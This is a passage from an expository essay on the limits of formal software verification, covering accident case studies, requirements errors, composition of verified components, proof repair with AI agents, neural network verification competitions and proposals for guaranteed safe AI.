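Indonesian investigators called both the design of MCAS and its certification "inadequate", The Phnom Penh Post reported, and noted that the flight manual and crew training left MCAS out. They also found that the sensor was miscalibrated and that maintenance crews had missed the fault. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) counts nine contributing factors in the investigators' report. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* devoted a chapter to production pressure at Boeing, and blamed the company's management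 and the FAA's oversight as well as the engineers' assumptions. These are failures in how an organisation arrives at W and S, and no proof about the finished program would reveal them.

### Mars Polar Lander

In December 1999 a NASA spacecraft disappeared while landing on Mars. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody knows for certain what happened, but a review board thought the software had most likely shut the engines down too early. Sensors in the legs were supposed to signal touchdown. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt could trigger the same signal, and the software would have stored it. The software began to act on touchdown signals at a height of about 40 metres, and the stored one would have stopped the engines.

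Engineers knew that the Mars Polar Lander's legs could produce false signals as they unfolded, but the requirements they gave the programmers did not mention this. Anyone who tried to prove the system's requirement (R) from the assumptions about the world (W) and the software specification (S) could not have completed the proof if W included the false signals. The case therefore supports this method better than the 737 MAX does, where one of the premises was already false.

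### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 a radar station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, it took about 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

This example opens *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk that Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He argued that programmers first form a model of the world, which keeps some details and discards the rest, and then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. Traffic lights, for instance, often use a model in which a vehicle is something that contains enough metal to trigger a detector in the road. Cyclists don't fit this model, so they may wait a long time for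 a green light.

A proof of correctness compares a program with its specification, and both rest on the same model of the world. Smith therefore wanted to call the result "relative consistency". The proof cannot show that the model omits something important, such as the moon. Simulations have the same weakness because their builders use the same model. But the system acts in the world itself, which includes everything the model omits. Smith concluded that people should trust a system mainly because it has worked for a long time where it is used, but nobody wants to test a system that launches nuclear missiles this way.

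Smith's supporting point that proofs reached only to programs of several hundred lines is out of date, because recent proofs about xv6 and Signal go far beyond that. His main argument does not depend on size, though, and the crashes at Warsaw and of the 737 MAX support it. He is less convincing when he says there is no reason to think that a formal specification and proof would have exposed the problem with the moon. To derive "the alarm sounds only for missiles", the engineers would have needed a premise such as "only missiles return echoes like these", and somebody reading that premise might have thought of the moon. Still, nobody can be sure of thinking of everything. Smith pointed out that a contract for a refrigerator would never include a requirement that it not fling projectiles across the room when the door opens.

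### How often requirements are to blame

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has long argued that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements, including wrong assumptions about the environment in which the software runs, and that few stem from coding errors. If she is right, making it easier to prove that programs satisfy their specifications will prevent few such accidents.

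The best-known figures come from a 1993 paper by Robyn Lutz, summarised by Colyer (2017) in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz examined the software errors that engineers had found while testing the spacecraft Voyager and Galileo, and identified those that could have had serious or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. These errors arose most commonly because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because programmers had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system.

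Engineers found the errors during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together. Programmers had already tested the parts separately and removed many ordinary coding mistakes, so requirements errors were bound to make up a large share of the rest. That share may be a fair guide to what remains in carefully tested software, but we can infer little from it about software in general. The engineers also caught these errors before launch, so none of them caused an accident.

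Later work emphasizes missing requirements more than wrong ones. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined changes to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after something had gone wrong in flight. They were surprised to find that the earlier requirements had rarely been wrong. Engineers were mostly adding new requirements to handle rare events or hardware that had failed or underperformed. In the scheme's terms, W had stopped being true. In a more recent NASA study of aerospace software errors, 40% came from missing code. This is compatible with Leveson's claim but does not establish it, since code can be missing because nobody asked for it or because a programmer forgot it.

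Some serious accidents do come from coding errors. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Jackson cites it as a case of relatively straightforward programming errors. In one, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check. Verification could have caught that error. But the manufacturer had also removed hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models, so one could also classify the accidents as design failures.

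That ambiguity affects every count of this kind. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it, and one who does so will find the requirements at fault. None of these studies used a representative sample of accidents, either. Leveson's claim is plausible for aircraft and spacecraft, where years of testing and review remove most coding errors before flight. In industries that test less, coding errors probably cause a larger share of the harm.

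### Putting the physics into the model

Researchers in formal methods answer Smith by making the software's surroundings part of what they verify. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes several ways to do this. In one, the four-variable model, engineers write down separately how the quantities in the world behave, how the sensors turn them into inputs, what the software does with the inputs, and how its outputs act on the world. For the A320, the relation between being on the runway and having two compressed struts would have been a separate formula, which somebody who knew about landing gear could have challenged.

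Hybrid-system proofs go furthest in this direction. A hybrid system combines the discrete steps of a program with continuous motion described by differential equations. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system then under development for the FAA that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They worked out the positions and speeds from which each instruction is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They counted an instruction as safe if the two aircraft would never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

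A simplified case gives the flavour. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. If h is the height gained, v the rate of climb and a the vertical acceleration, the motion is:

```
dh/dt = v        dv/dt = a  until v = 25, then 0
```

Accelerating at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches its full rate of climb in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Climbing the other 61 feet takes another 2.4 seconds. The instruction is therefore safe if the pilot gets it at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. Unlike a simulation, the proof covers every combination of speeds and distances that the model allows.

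Jeannin and colleagues compared their results with the version of ACAS X then in development and found situations in which its advice conflicted with their theorem. The advice came from a large table that a computer had optimised, so nobody could have found these conflicts by reading the program. Proving that the software looked up the table correctly would not have revealed them either.

The theorem still depends on assumptions. In the simplified case, a pilot who takes five seconds to react needs 10.6 seconds of warning instead of 5.6, so an instruction that arrives eight seconds ahead is no longer safe. Engineers can put the delay into the model, but then they have to assume a longest delay. They also have to make assumptions about how the other aircraft moves and how accurate the sensors are. The assumption about the pilot's delay is similar to the assumption about prompt pilots that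 failed on the 737 MAX, but here the assumption is a number, and engineers can calculate what happens if it is wrong.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Another precaution is to have the system check W as it operates. In Jackson's lift, the part of the software that provides the service relies on the motor, the cable and the sensors working. Separate safety software checks for signs that any of them has failed, and takes over if it finds one. For example, the car should start to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting. If it does not, something in W is false, and the safety software can stop the motor.

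Stefan Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that derives such checks from a hybrid model. It comes with a proof that as long as the measurements pass the checks, the observed behaviour fits the model, so the theorem about the model still applies.

A simple comparison of the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors would have detected the fault, since their readings differed by about 20 degrees on one accident flight and 59 on the other. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and keeps MCAS from acting if the readings differ too much.

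Comparing sensors with one another assumes that they will not fail in the same way at the same time. On an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast near Perpignan in 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at almost the same angle, and the monitoring software rejected data from the third, which was working. The software's landing tests in the Warsaw accident had a similar weakness. Strut compression and wheel speed were not independent evidence of a landing, because high speed kept weight off the struts and, with the water, kept the wheel from gripping the runway.

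A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when a check fails. A lift can stop, and a 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. An A320 has no such fallback when its software cannot determine whether it has landed, because opening the thrust reversers may be fatal if the aircraft is still in the air, and so may keeping them shut if it is on the runway.

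## Why whole complex systems are still not fully verified

A bank or an airliner depends on many programs, and nobody has yet verified a whole system of that size. Two researchers with AI agents can now verify a small kernel in 102 days, which might make it more feasible to verify a large system one part at a time. But even if engineers verified every part, the proofs would not automatically add up to a proof about the whole, which is one reason such systems remain unverified.

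### Two correct programs that fail together

Suppose the bank separately verifies the program in its cash machine and the program on the central server that keeps the accounts. Each proof makes an assumption about the other program. Let E be "the server eventually records the debit" and G be "the machine eventually pays out the notes". The two theorems are:

```
cash machine:  E → G
server:        G → E
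```

Both theorems can be true of two programs that wait for each other forever. The machine holds the notes until the server records the debit, and the server waits for the machine to report that it has paid out, so the customer gets nothing. E and G are then both false, which makes both implications true.

Circular assumptions can be harmless when the guarantees are safety properties. Suppose two programs exchange messages over a network that delivers them unchanged, and each is proved to send only well-formed messages as long as every message it has received so far was well formed. Then neither program ever sends a malformed message. The first program to do so would have received only well-formed messages until then, which its theorem shows is impossible. This argument relies on there being a first bad event. It does not work for E and G, because when a good event never happens, there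 is no first moment at which the guarantee fails.

Two proofs can also leave a gap when they make different assumptions about the same messages. Suppose the cash machine repeats its request if it gets no reply within 30 seconds. The machine's proof assumes that the server will recognise the repeat, but the server's proof assumes that every request is a new withdrawal. A customer asks for 60 pounds, the server debits the account, and its reply is lost. The machine repeats the request and the server debits another 60 pounds, so the customer is charged 120 pounds for a 60-pound withdrawal even though both proofs are valid.

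In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A reader on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, objected that combining verified components is among the most common ways for verified code to fail in production. Two programs can each satisfy their own specification and still violate a property of the whole system.

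The disagreement depends on what "shared" means. De Moura is right if somebody specifies the whole system ("each withdrawal causes exactly one debit") and proves that the parts' guarantees imply that specification. The xv6 researchers did this inside one kernel. But in the bank, neither program's specification covers the number of debits per withdrawal, so further proofs about either program alone would not reveal the mistake.

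Engineers sometimes prove that the parts of a system are correct but only assume that the parts are connected correctly. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers proved statements about each of its components, called chips, separately, but they assumed without proof that the "bus" which ties those statements together is correct.

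### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated how often such gaps cause trouble. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

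| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Most of the bugs there came from false assumptions. Verdi's server was written as if a single network read would always return a client's entire request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data.

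IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its shim layer, but when the prover crashed, its build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this requirement. An application programmer who expected it could still have ended up with an error like the bank's double debit.

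The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in the protocols, though they looked specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four similar unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component fails only if somebody makes a mistake in the program and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide it, whereas a single mistake is enough to make the shim layer fail.

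The study covers three prototypes and is nine years old, and later evidence is patchy. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the obstacles to wider use, cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, reports bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these programs follow it. Antithesis still thinks the programs would have had far more bugs without the specification.

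Proofs about compiled programs, such as those from OSS-Verify, cover all the code in the file, including much of the shim layer. But they still depend on the formal model of Linux, which can contain mistakes.

### Forty million lines

The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code, while Linux has about 40 million, or 6,000 times as many. If effort grew in proportion to size, the two researchers who verified xv6 would need about 1,700 years to verify Linux. Effort probably grows faster than that, because each function has to preserve the invariants of all the data it can affect. A program with twice as many functions and twice as many invariants may therefore need four times as many checks.

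The essay on cyber resilience reaches a similar conclusion from a few earlier measurements. The length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the specification, and in seL4 the specification grew roughly in line with the code. If P is the effort for a program of L lines, a program of n lines should take:

```
effort = P × (n / L)²
```

If effort grows with the square of code size, and 10,000 lines take eight person-years, an optimistic figure for seL4, then verifying Linux would take 128 million person-years. This estimate depends heavily on whether the proof can be divided. If engineers could split Linux into 4,000 independent modules of 10,000 lines, the modules would take 32,000 person-years in total, plus the work of proving that they fit together. But Linux's modules share memory and locks, so they are not independent. However, much of Linux consists of drivers for devices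 that any given computer lacks, so a useful proof could omit most of the code.

AI agents have made P much smaller. Based on the twenty person-years that seL4 actually took, the formula predicts almost nine for xv6. The xv6 proof took little more than half a person-year, a speed-up of about sixteen times, though the kernel was in some ways harder. The essay's most plausible range for the next few years was three to ten times. Its limit for a major project is 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the labour that went into Linux up to 2008. A sixteenfold speed-up would bring about 775,000 lines within that limit, or 2% of Linux. This is a rough guess from two kernels, and agents may well get faster.

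For now, engineers choose small parts where a proof would be especially useful. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes the company's first theorems about unmodified kernel code written in the language Rust. Linux contains more than 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2% of its code, but some of them process data from apps and devices that an attacker may control. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes its verification campaign as probably the largest for any software library. Its proofs cover only some kinds of error, such as reading outside an array or using memory before anything has been stored in it.

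### Programs that keep changing

A proof covers one version of a program. Suppose the bank adds a one-pound fee to every withdrawal, and the program now subtracts amount + 1 but still checks only that amount ≤ balance. A customer who withdraws their whole balance ends up with −1, so the old proof rightly no longer works. Changing the check to amount + 1 ≤ balance makes the program safe again, but somebody still has to update the proof, a task engineers call proof repair.

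Proofs can also break when nothing is wrong. De Moura notes that proofs built on heuristic solvers often fail after the solver is updated or a developer rewrites a specification without changing its meaning.

AI agents are good at verification work. Lean (2026) reports on Ilya Sergey's verification of the borrow checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. Claude repaired proofs, applied established patterns to new cases and handled routine steps. The project produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. New proof strategies still needed human insight, and reasoning about function calls took two days.

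Contributors to the Rust verification campaign work on a separate copy of the standard library, where automatic checks run thousands of proofs and can show when a change has broken one. Even so, the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* says a fully verified library is not expected "overnight".

Proof repair is harder to automate when a change alters what the program is supposed to do, because the theorem also has to change and somebody must judge whether the new one is right. For the bank's fee, an agent could propose either "the customer pays amount + 1" or "the customer receives amount − 1", and prove a program correct for each. Linux developers accept thousands of changes for every new version. Even if agents repaired every proof immediately, people might not be able to review the new specifications fast enough.

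### Languages without a fixed meaning

A proof about source code needs a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has no complete formal semantics. Vendors added their own extensions, and the developers of one COBOL compiler say that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard would reject most existing COBOL code. Researchers who attempted a semantics in the 1990s said it applied to "40% of COBOL". There is also a lot of COBOL code. De Moura mentions that Amazon used AI to modernise 40 million lines of it for Toyota alone, as many as in all of Linux.

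Engineers can avoid the problem by verifying the compiled program. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that programs in different languages all end up as machine code, so one model of the machine can cover them all. Leip gives the same reason for working on x86 programs. Much COBOL runs on mainframes with a different instruction set, which would need its own model, but writing one is a finite task.

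Finding out what the program is supposed to do may be harder. The people who wrote it have often left, and the code may be the only complete record of the rules it applies. Engineers could translate it into a modern language and prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. This would be useful, but the new version would keep every old mistake. Someone who knows how the pension or tax is supposed to work has to read the rules to find those mistakes.

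### Crashes, delays and other people's services

Verdi's and Chapar's developers set out to prove only safety properties, although people copy data to several servers mainly to keep the service running. A crashed server can't violate a safety property, because it does nothing. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made servers crash or hang.

Proofs of liveness need extra assumptions, such as that the network eventually delivers messages and that the program doesn't run out of memory. In Verdi, for example, the leading server crashed when a server more than 500,000 requests behind rejoined the others, because the leader ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof did not cover stack memory. Each server that took over as leader could crash the same way, until the whole system was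 down.

Deadlines are even harder to verify, because running time depends on the processor, its caches and whatever else the machine is doing. Paulson suggests proving that a sorting program sorts and testing whether it is fast enough. That division is sensible for most software, but for software with strict deadlines, such as an aircraft's controls, much of the evidence that it works correctly would have to come from tests.

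Many systems also depend on code that their engineers did not write. Chapar used a standard library function to send messages. If a message was too large, the function failed but left the start of the message in a buffer, where it could join with the next one. Other servers then stored data that no client had sent. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour, so even a careful engineer could have written the wrong assumption into the proof.

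Chapar's engineers could at least read the library's code. A bank that uses another company's payment service usually can't read the service's code, and the company may change it at any time. The bank can prove that its own program never overdraws an account, whatever the service replies, but not that a payment will arrive, because that depends on the other company's computers.

### Operators and old habits

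People also have to run these systems. If a server's last log entry was incomplete, one of Verdi's bugs made the server crash every time it restarted. An administrator could fix this safely by deleting the entry, but only after diagnosing the problem correctly. Operators also use management tools, which accounted for 160 of the 555 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues sampled from unverified systems, compared with 12 in protocols.

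Engineers can verify management tools, but stating a useful theorem about the person who uses them is harder. An administrator needs the power to delete data and restore backups. A theorem that covers every command an administrator might give can't guarantee that customers' data will survive, and one that assumes the administrator never deletes the wrong thing doesn't apply when somebody does. Software can reduce the risk by delaying deletions or requiring a second person's approval, and engineers can prove that it enforces those rules.

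A verified program helps only if people use it. Researchers spent about ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, but most developers stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. The two offer different functions, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications to switch. The verified compiler CompCert produces slower programs than ordinary compilers, which use optimizations that nobody had verified for CompCert. According to the essay on cyber resilience, there is also a problem of incentives, because verifying a free library would benefit all its users but its few maintainers would have to do most of the work.

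AI can help with much of this, for example by giving a verified library the same functions as the one it replaces. OSS-Verify verifies libraries that people already use, so they don't have to switch to new ones, and Anthropic and Theorem did the work instead of the maintainers. But the maintainers still have to accept the repairs, and companies that run power stations or hospitals can be slow to install even urgent security fixes.

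### A verified stack or a list of proved properties

De Moura expects engineers to rebuild the most important software layer by layer, with proofs. They would start by verifying existing code, then reconstruct cryptography, core libraries, databases, network protocols and compilers in Lean. Everyone could use the results and check the proofs. His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library that Claude converted to Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. Two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy that theorem too, but they would fail zlib's existing tests, which the new version passed. De Moura acknowledges a real gap between this conversion and a verified software stack.

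Anthropic also seems to regard today's limits as temporary, since it titled one chapter of its OSS-Verify report "This is just the beginning". So far, the x86 and xv6 proofs support that view, because they go beyond OSS-Verify's single-threaded RISC-V programs.

Paulson doubts that the verification of a real system can ever be complete, even with unlimited effort. By contrast, he compares the usual view of verification to climbing Everest, where stopping just short of the summit counts as failure. After Avra Cohn verified parts of a microprocessor called VIPER, she felt that others were overselling her proof and wrote about what it left out. Even a complete proof of the design would have treated silicon as perfectly digital. Engineers could replace that model with finer ones, down to particle physics, but particle physics is also a model.

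He therefore recommends proving what is worth proving and testing the rest. Computer Things' *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* (2023) bases this choice on cost, treating a part as worth verifying if its bugs would cost more than the proof. As proofs get cheaper, more parts become worth verifying. Even an incomplete effort can be useful. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

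Keles, who is optimistic about the technology, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions the proof depends on. He argues that when proofs took years, peer review and researchers' reputations gave some protection against trivial theorems, but AI has perhaps multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold. He also doubts that every part of a system has a single definition of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, which is a matter of taste.

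His proposal is good and makes de Moura's plan easier to judge. It is realistic to aim for a stack in which every layer has a published list of proved properties, but not for one in which nothing can go wrong. Paulson's argument doesn't count against the first goal. Proofs that take less work to produce will probably make large systems much less difficult to verify and remove most of the labour of repairing proofs, and they make it practical to verify old programs as machine code. But a bank can't use them to find out which property should hold across all its programs, what a forty-year-old pension program was meant to do, or how another company's service will behave tomorrow.

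## Systems that contain learned models

Many systems now include a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions. A bank may use one to read cheques, and a drone may use one to steer. The most common kind is a neural network, which after training is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. This makes it easy to describe formally, but proving something useful about it is much harder, partly because networks are large and partly because people tend to train a model when they can't write down exactly what the program should do.

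### A network with two units

To verify a neural network, an engineer chooses an input region and an output condition. A tool then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. The region usually contains far too many inputs to test individually, so the tool calculates bounds on the output of each unit, one of the small calculations that make up the network.

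Suppose a drone has two height sensors with readings x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a tiny network measures how much they disagree:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y  = h₁ + h₂
```

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every pair of readings.

The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't settle the question, because 2 is more than 1.5. It is too loose because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, without using the connection between them. h₁ reaches 1 only when the first sensor reads 1 and the second reads 0, and then h₂ is 0.

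The tool can recover the connection by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the condition holds. If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 0.9, the tool could have returned the readings 1 and 0 as a counterexample.

Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, which gives:

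```
h₁ ≤ (1 + z) / 2
h₂ ≤ (1 − z) / 2
```

When the tool adds these, z cancels out, leaving y ≤ 1. In a large network the straight-line bounds become loose too, so the best tools combine the two methods and split any case the bounds leave unresolved.

### The worst case

Each ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can skip most of these combinations in practice, because many units stay positive, or stay at zero, throughout a small input region. But no known method is fast for every network.

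Searching a ReLU network for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of other search problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test whose designer turns logic puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Each network input stands for one of those values. The first output reaches 1 if the values satisfy every condition, and the second is positive if any input is something other than 0 or 1. Finding an input for which the first output reaches 1 and the second is not positive is therefore the same as solving the puzzle.

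As with Rice's theorem, a particular network may still be easy to verify. Four of the tools in the competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### From ACAS Xu to VGGNet-16

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the system's large table of advice using much less memory. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. One property engineers want is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

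In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex, which splits a unit into cases only when necessary. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Ladner and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2026 each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks, and three tools answered all of them. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violates it.

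A network that passed all these tests could still direct an aircraft into a collision, because the properties concern one instruction at a time and not the flight that follows. Proving something about the flight would also require equations of motion, as in Jeannin and Platzer's work on ACAS X.

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of questions. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives the best result any tool achieved on five of these sets. The parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

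| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its classification | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The instructions make sense in certain situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a picture do not change its label | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
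| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to a picture do not change its label | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a picture do not change its label | About 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track, where an answer can be a proof or a counterexample. For the models that read traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved the property.

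A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the questions about VGGNet-16 allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units probably stay in one case. α,β-CROWN had more difficulty with six smaller image classifiers, although researchers had trained them to resist small changes. It ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them and failed to answer 2,994. One of these networks labels 85% of its test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% that the label stays correct when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The networks trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps labelled about 57% of pictures correctly, and the proofs for changes of that size covered about 35%.

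These tools are also less trustworthy than a proof assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, users mostly have to trust it. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support an answer with a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such mistakes, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. The organisers would like future tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Many of the tools also treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, when it actually uses rounded ones. This is a version of the mistake in Bentley's binary search, and it matters when an output is very close to the limit.

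### Language models

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGGNet-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2's prediction of the next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text inside the model change very slightly. The method estimates how much the outputs can change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, random tests and deliberate attacks exposed some false guarantees. A factor of 2 eliminated them, but the share of cases the method could certify at one setting fell from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by testing, the result is good evidence but not a proof.

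The largest published language models have about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. A theorem about them would also have to cover a much larger input region to be useful to their users, because changing a number in the third decimal place does not turn one word into another. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10^4701 possible prompts made of a thousand of them.

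OSS-Verify's theorems cover far more inputs than that, so the number is not an obstacle in itself. But those theorems are about programs that people wrote, with loops and data structures that a proof can follow, and nobody knows how to find a comparable structure in a trained language model.

The sentence filters in the competition come closest to verifying a chatbot. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate, unverified language model first converts the sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter then classifies. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, tools found a point that the filter misclassifies.

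It is hard to tell what those results mean for real conversations. A box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 failures may never occur. A box may also leave out a rewording that nobody thought to generate, so the proofs for the other 418 may not cover every way of asking the question.

### What would count as harmless

Even if a tool could verify any network in a second, somebody would still have to supply the output condition. For image classifiers, a convenient condition is that small changes to a picture should not change the label. For a chatbot, most people would want "it gives no harmful answer", which has no agreed formal statement.

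Harm would be difficult to specify even if people agreed about it. A parent whose child has swallowed some painkillers may ask a chatbot how many tablets are dangerous, and needs the answer immediately. The same answer could help someone else hurt themselves. No condition on the text of the answer can separate these cases, because it would have to mention who is asking and what they will do next. The formal model has no variable for either, just as the model of the cash machine has none for who is standing in front of it.

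An engineer could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and use its classifications as the specification. A proof would then show that the chatbot never gives an answer that the second network classifies as harmful. Such a proof might be useful, but every harmful answer the second network misses would count as safe.

Input regions can be just as hard to specify. A carmaker would like to prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, but there is no formula for "all camera images that show a pedestrian", which is why the car needs a network to find pedestrians.

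### World model, safety specification and verifier

Some researchers think formal guarantees for AI are still achievable if they concern the AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

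In Jackson's scheme, the world model plays the part of the domain assumptions (W), and what Dalrymple and colleagues call a safety specification is closer to the requirement (R). Their guarantee can also be a probability. In simplified form:

```
for every world model m in the chosen set:
    the probability, according to m, of an unacceptable effect ≤ ε
```

The set can contain many models because nobody is sure which is right. If one model of the traffic gives a self-driving car a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each trip, and another gives one in ten thousand, the engineer can claim only one in ten thousand.

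Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports their case for theory more than the idea of a guarantee, since bridge engineers work with estimates and add a generous safety margin.

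Their most demanding condition is that the world model must cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification. This may be manageable for a lift, but a chatbot's effects include whatever its users do with the answers.

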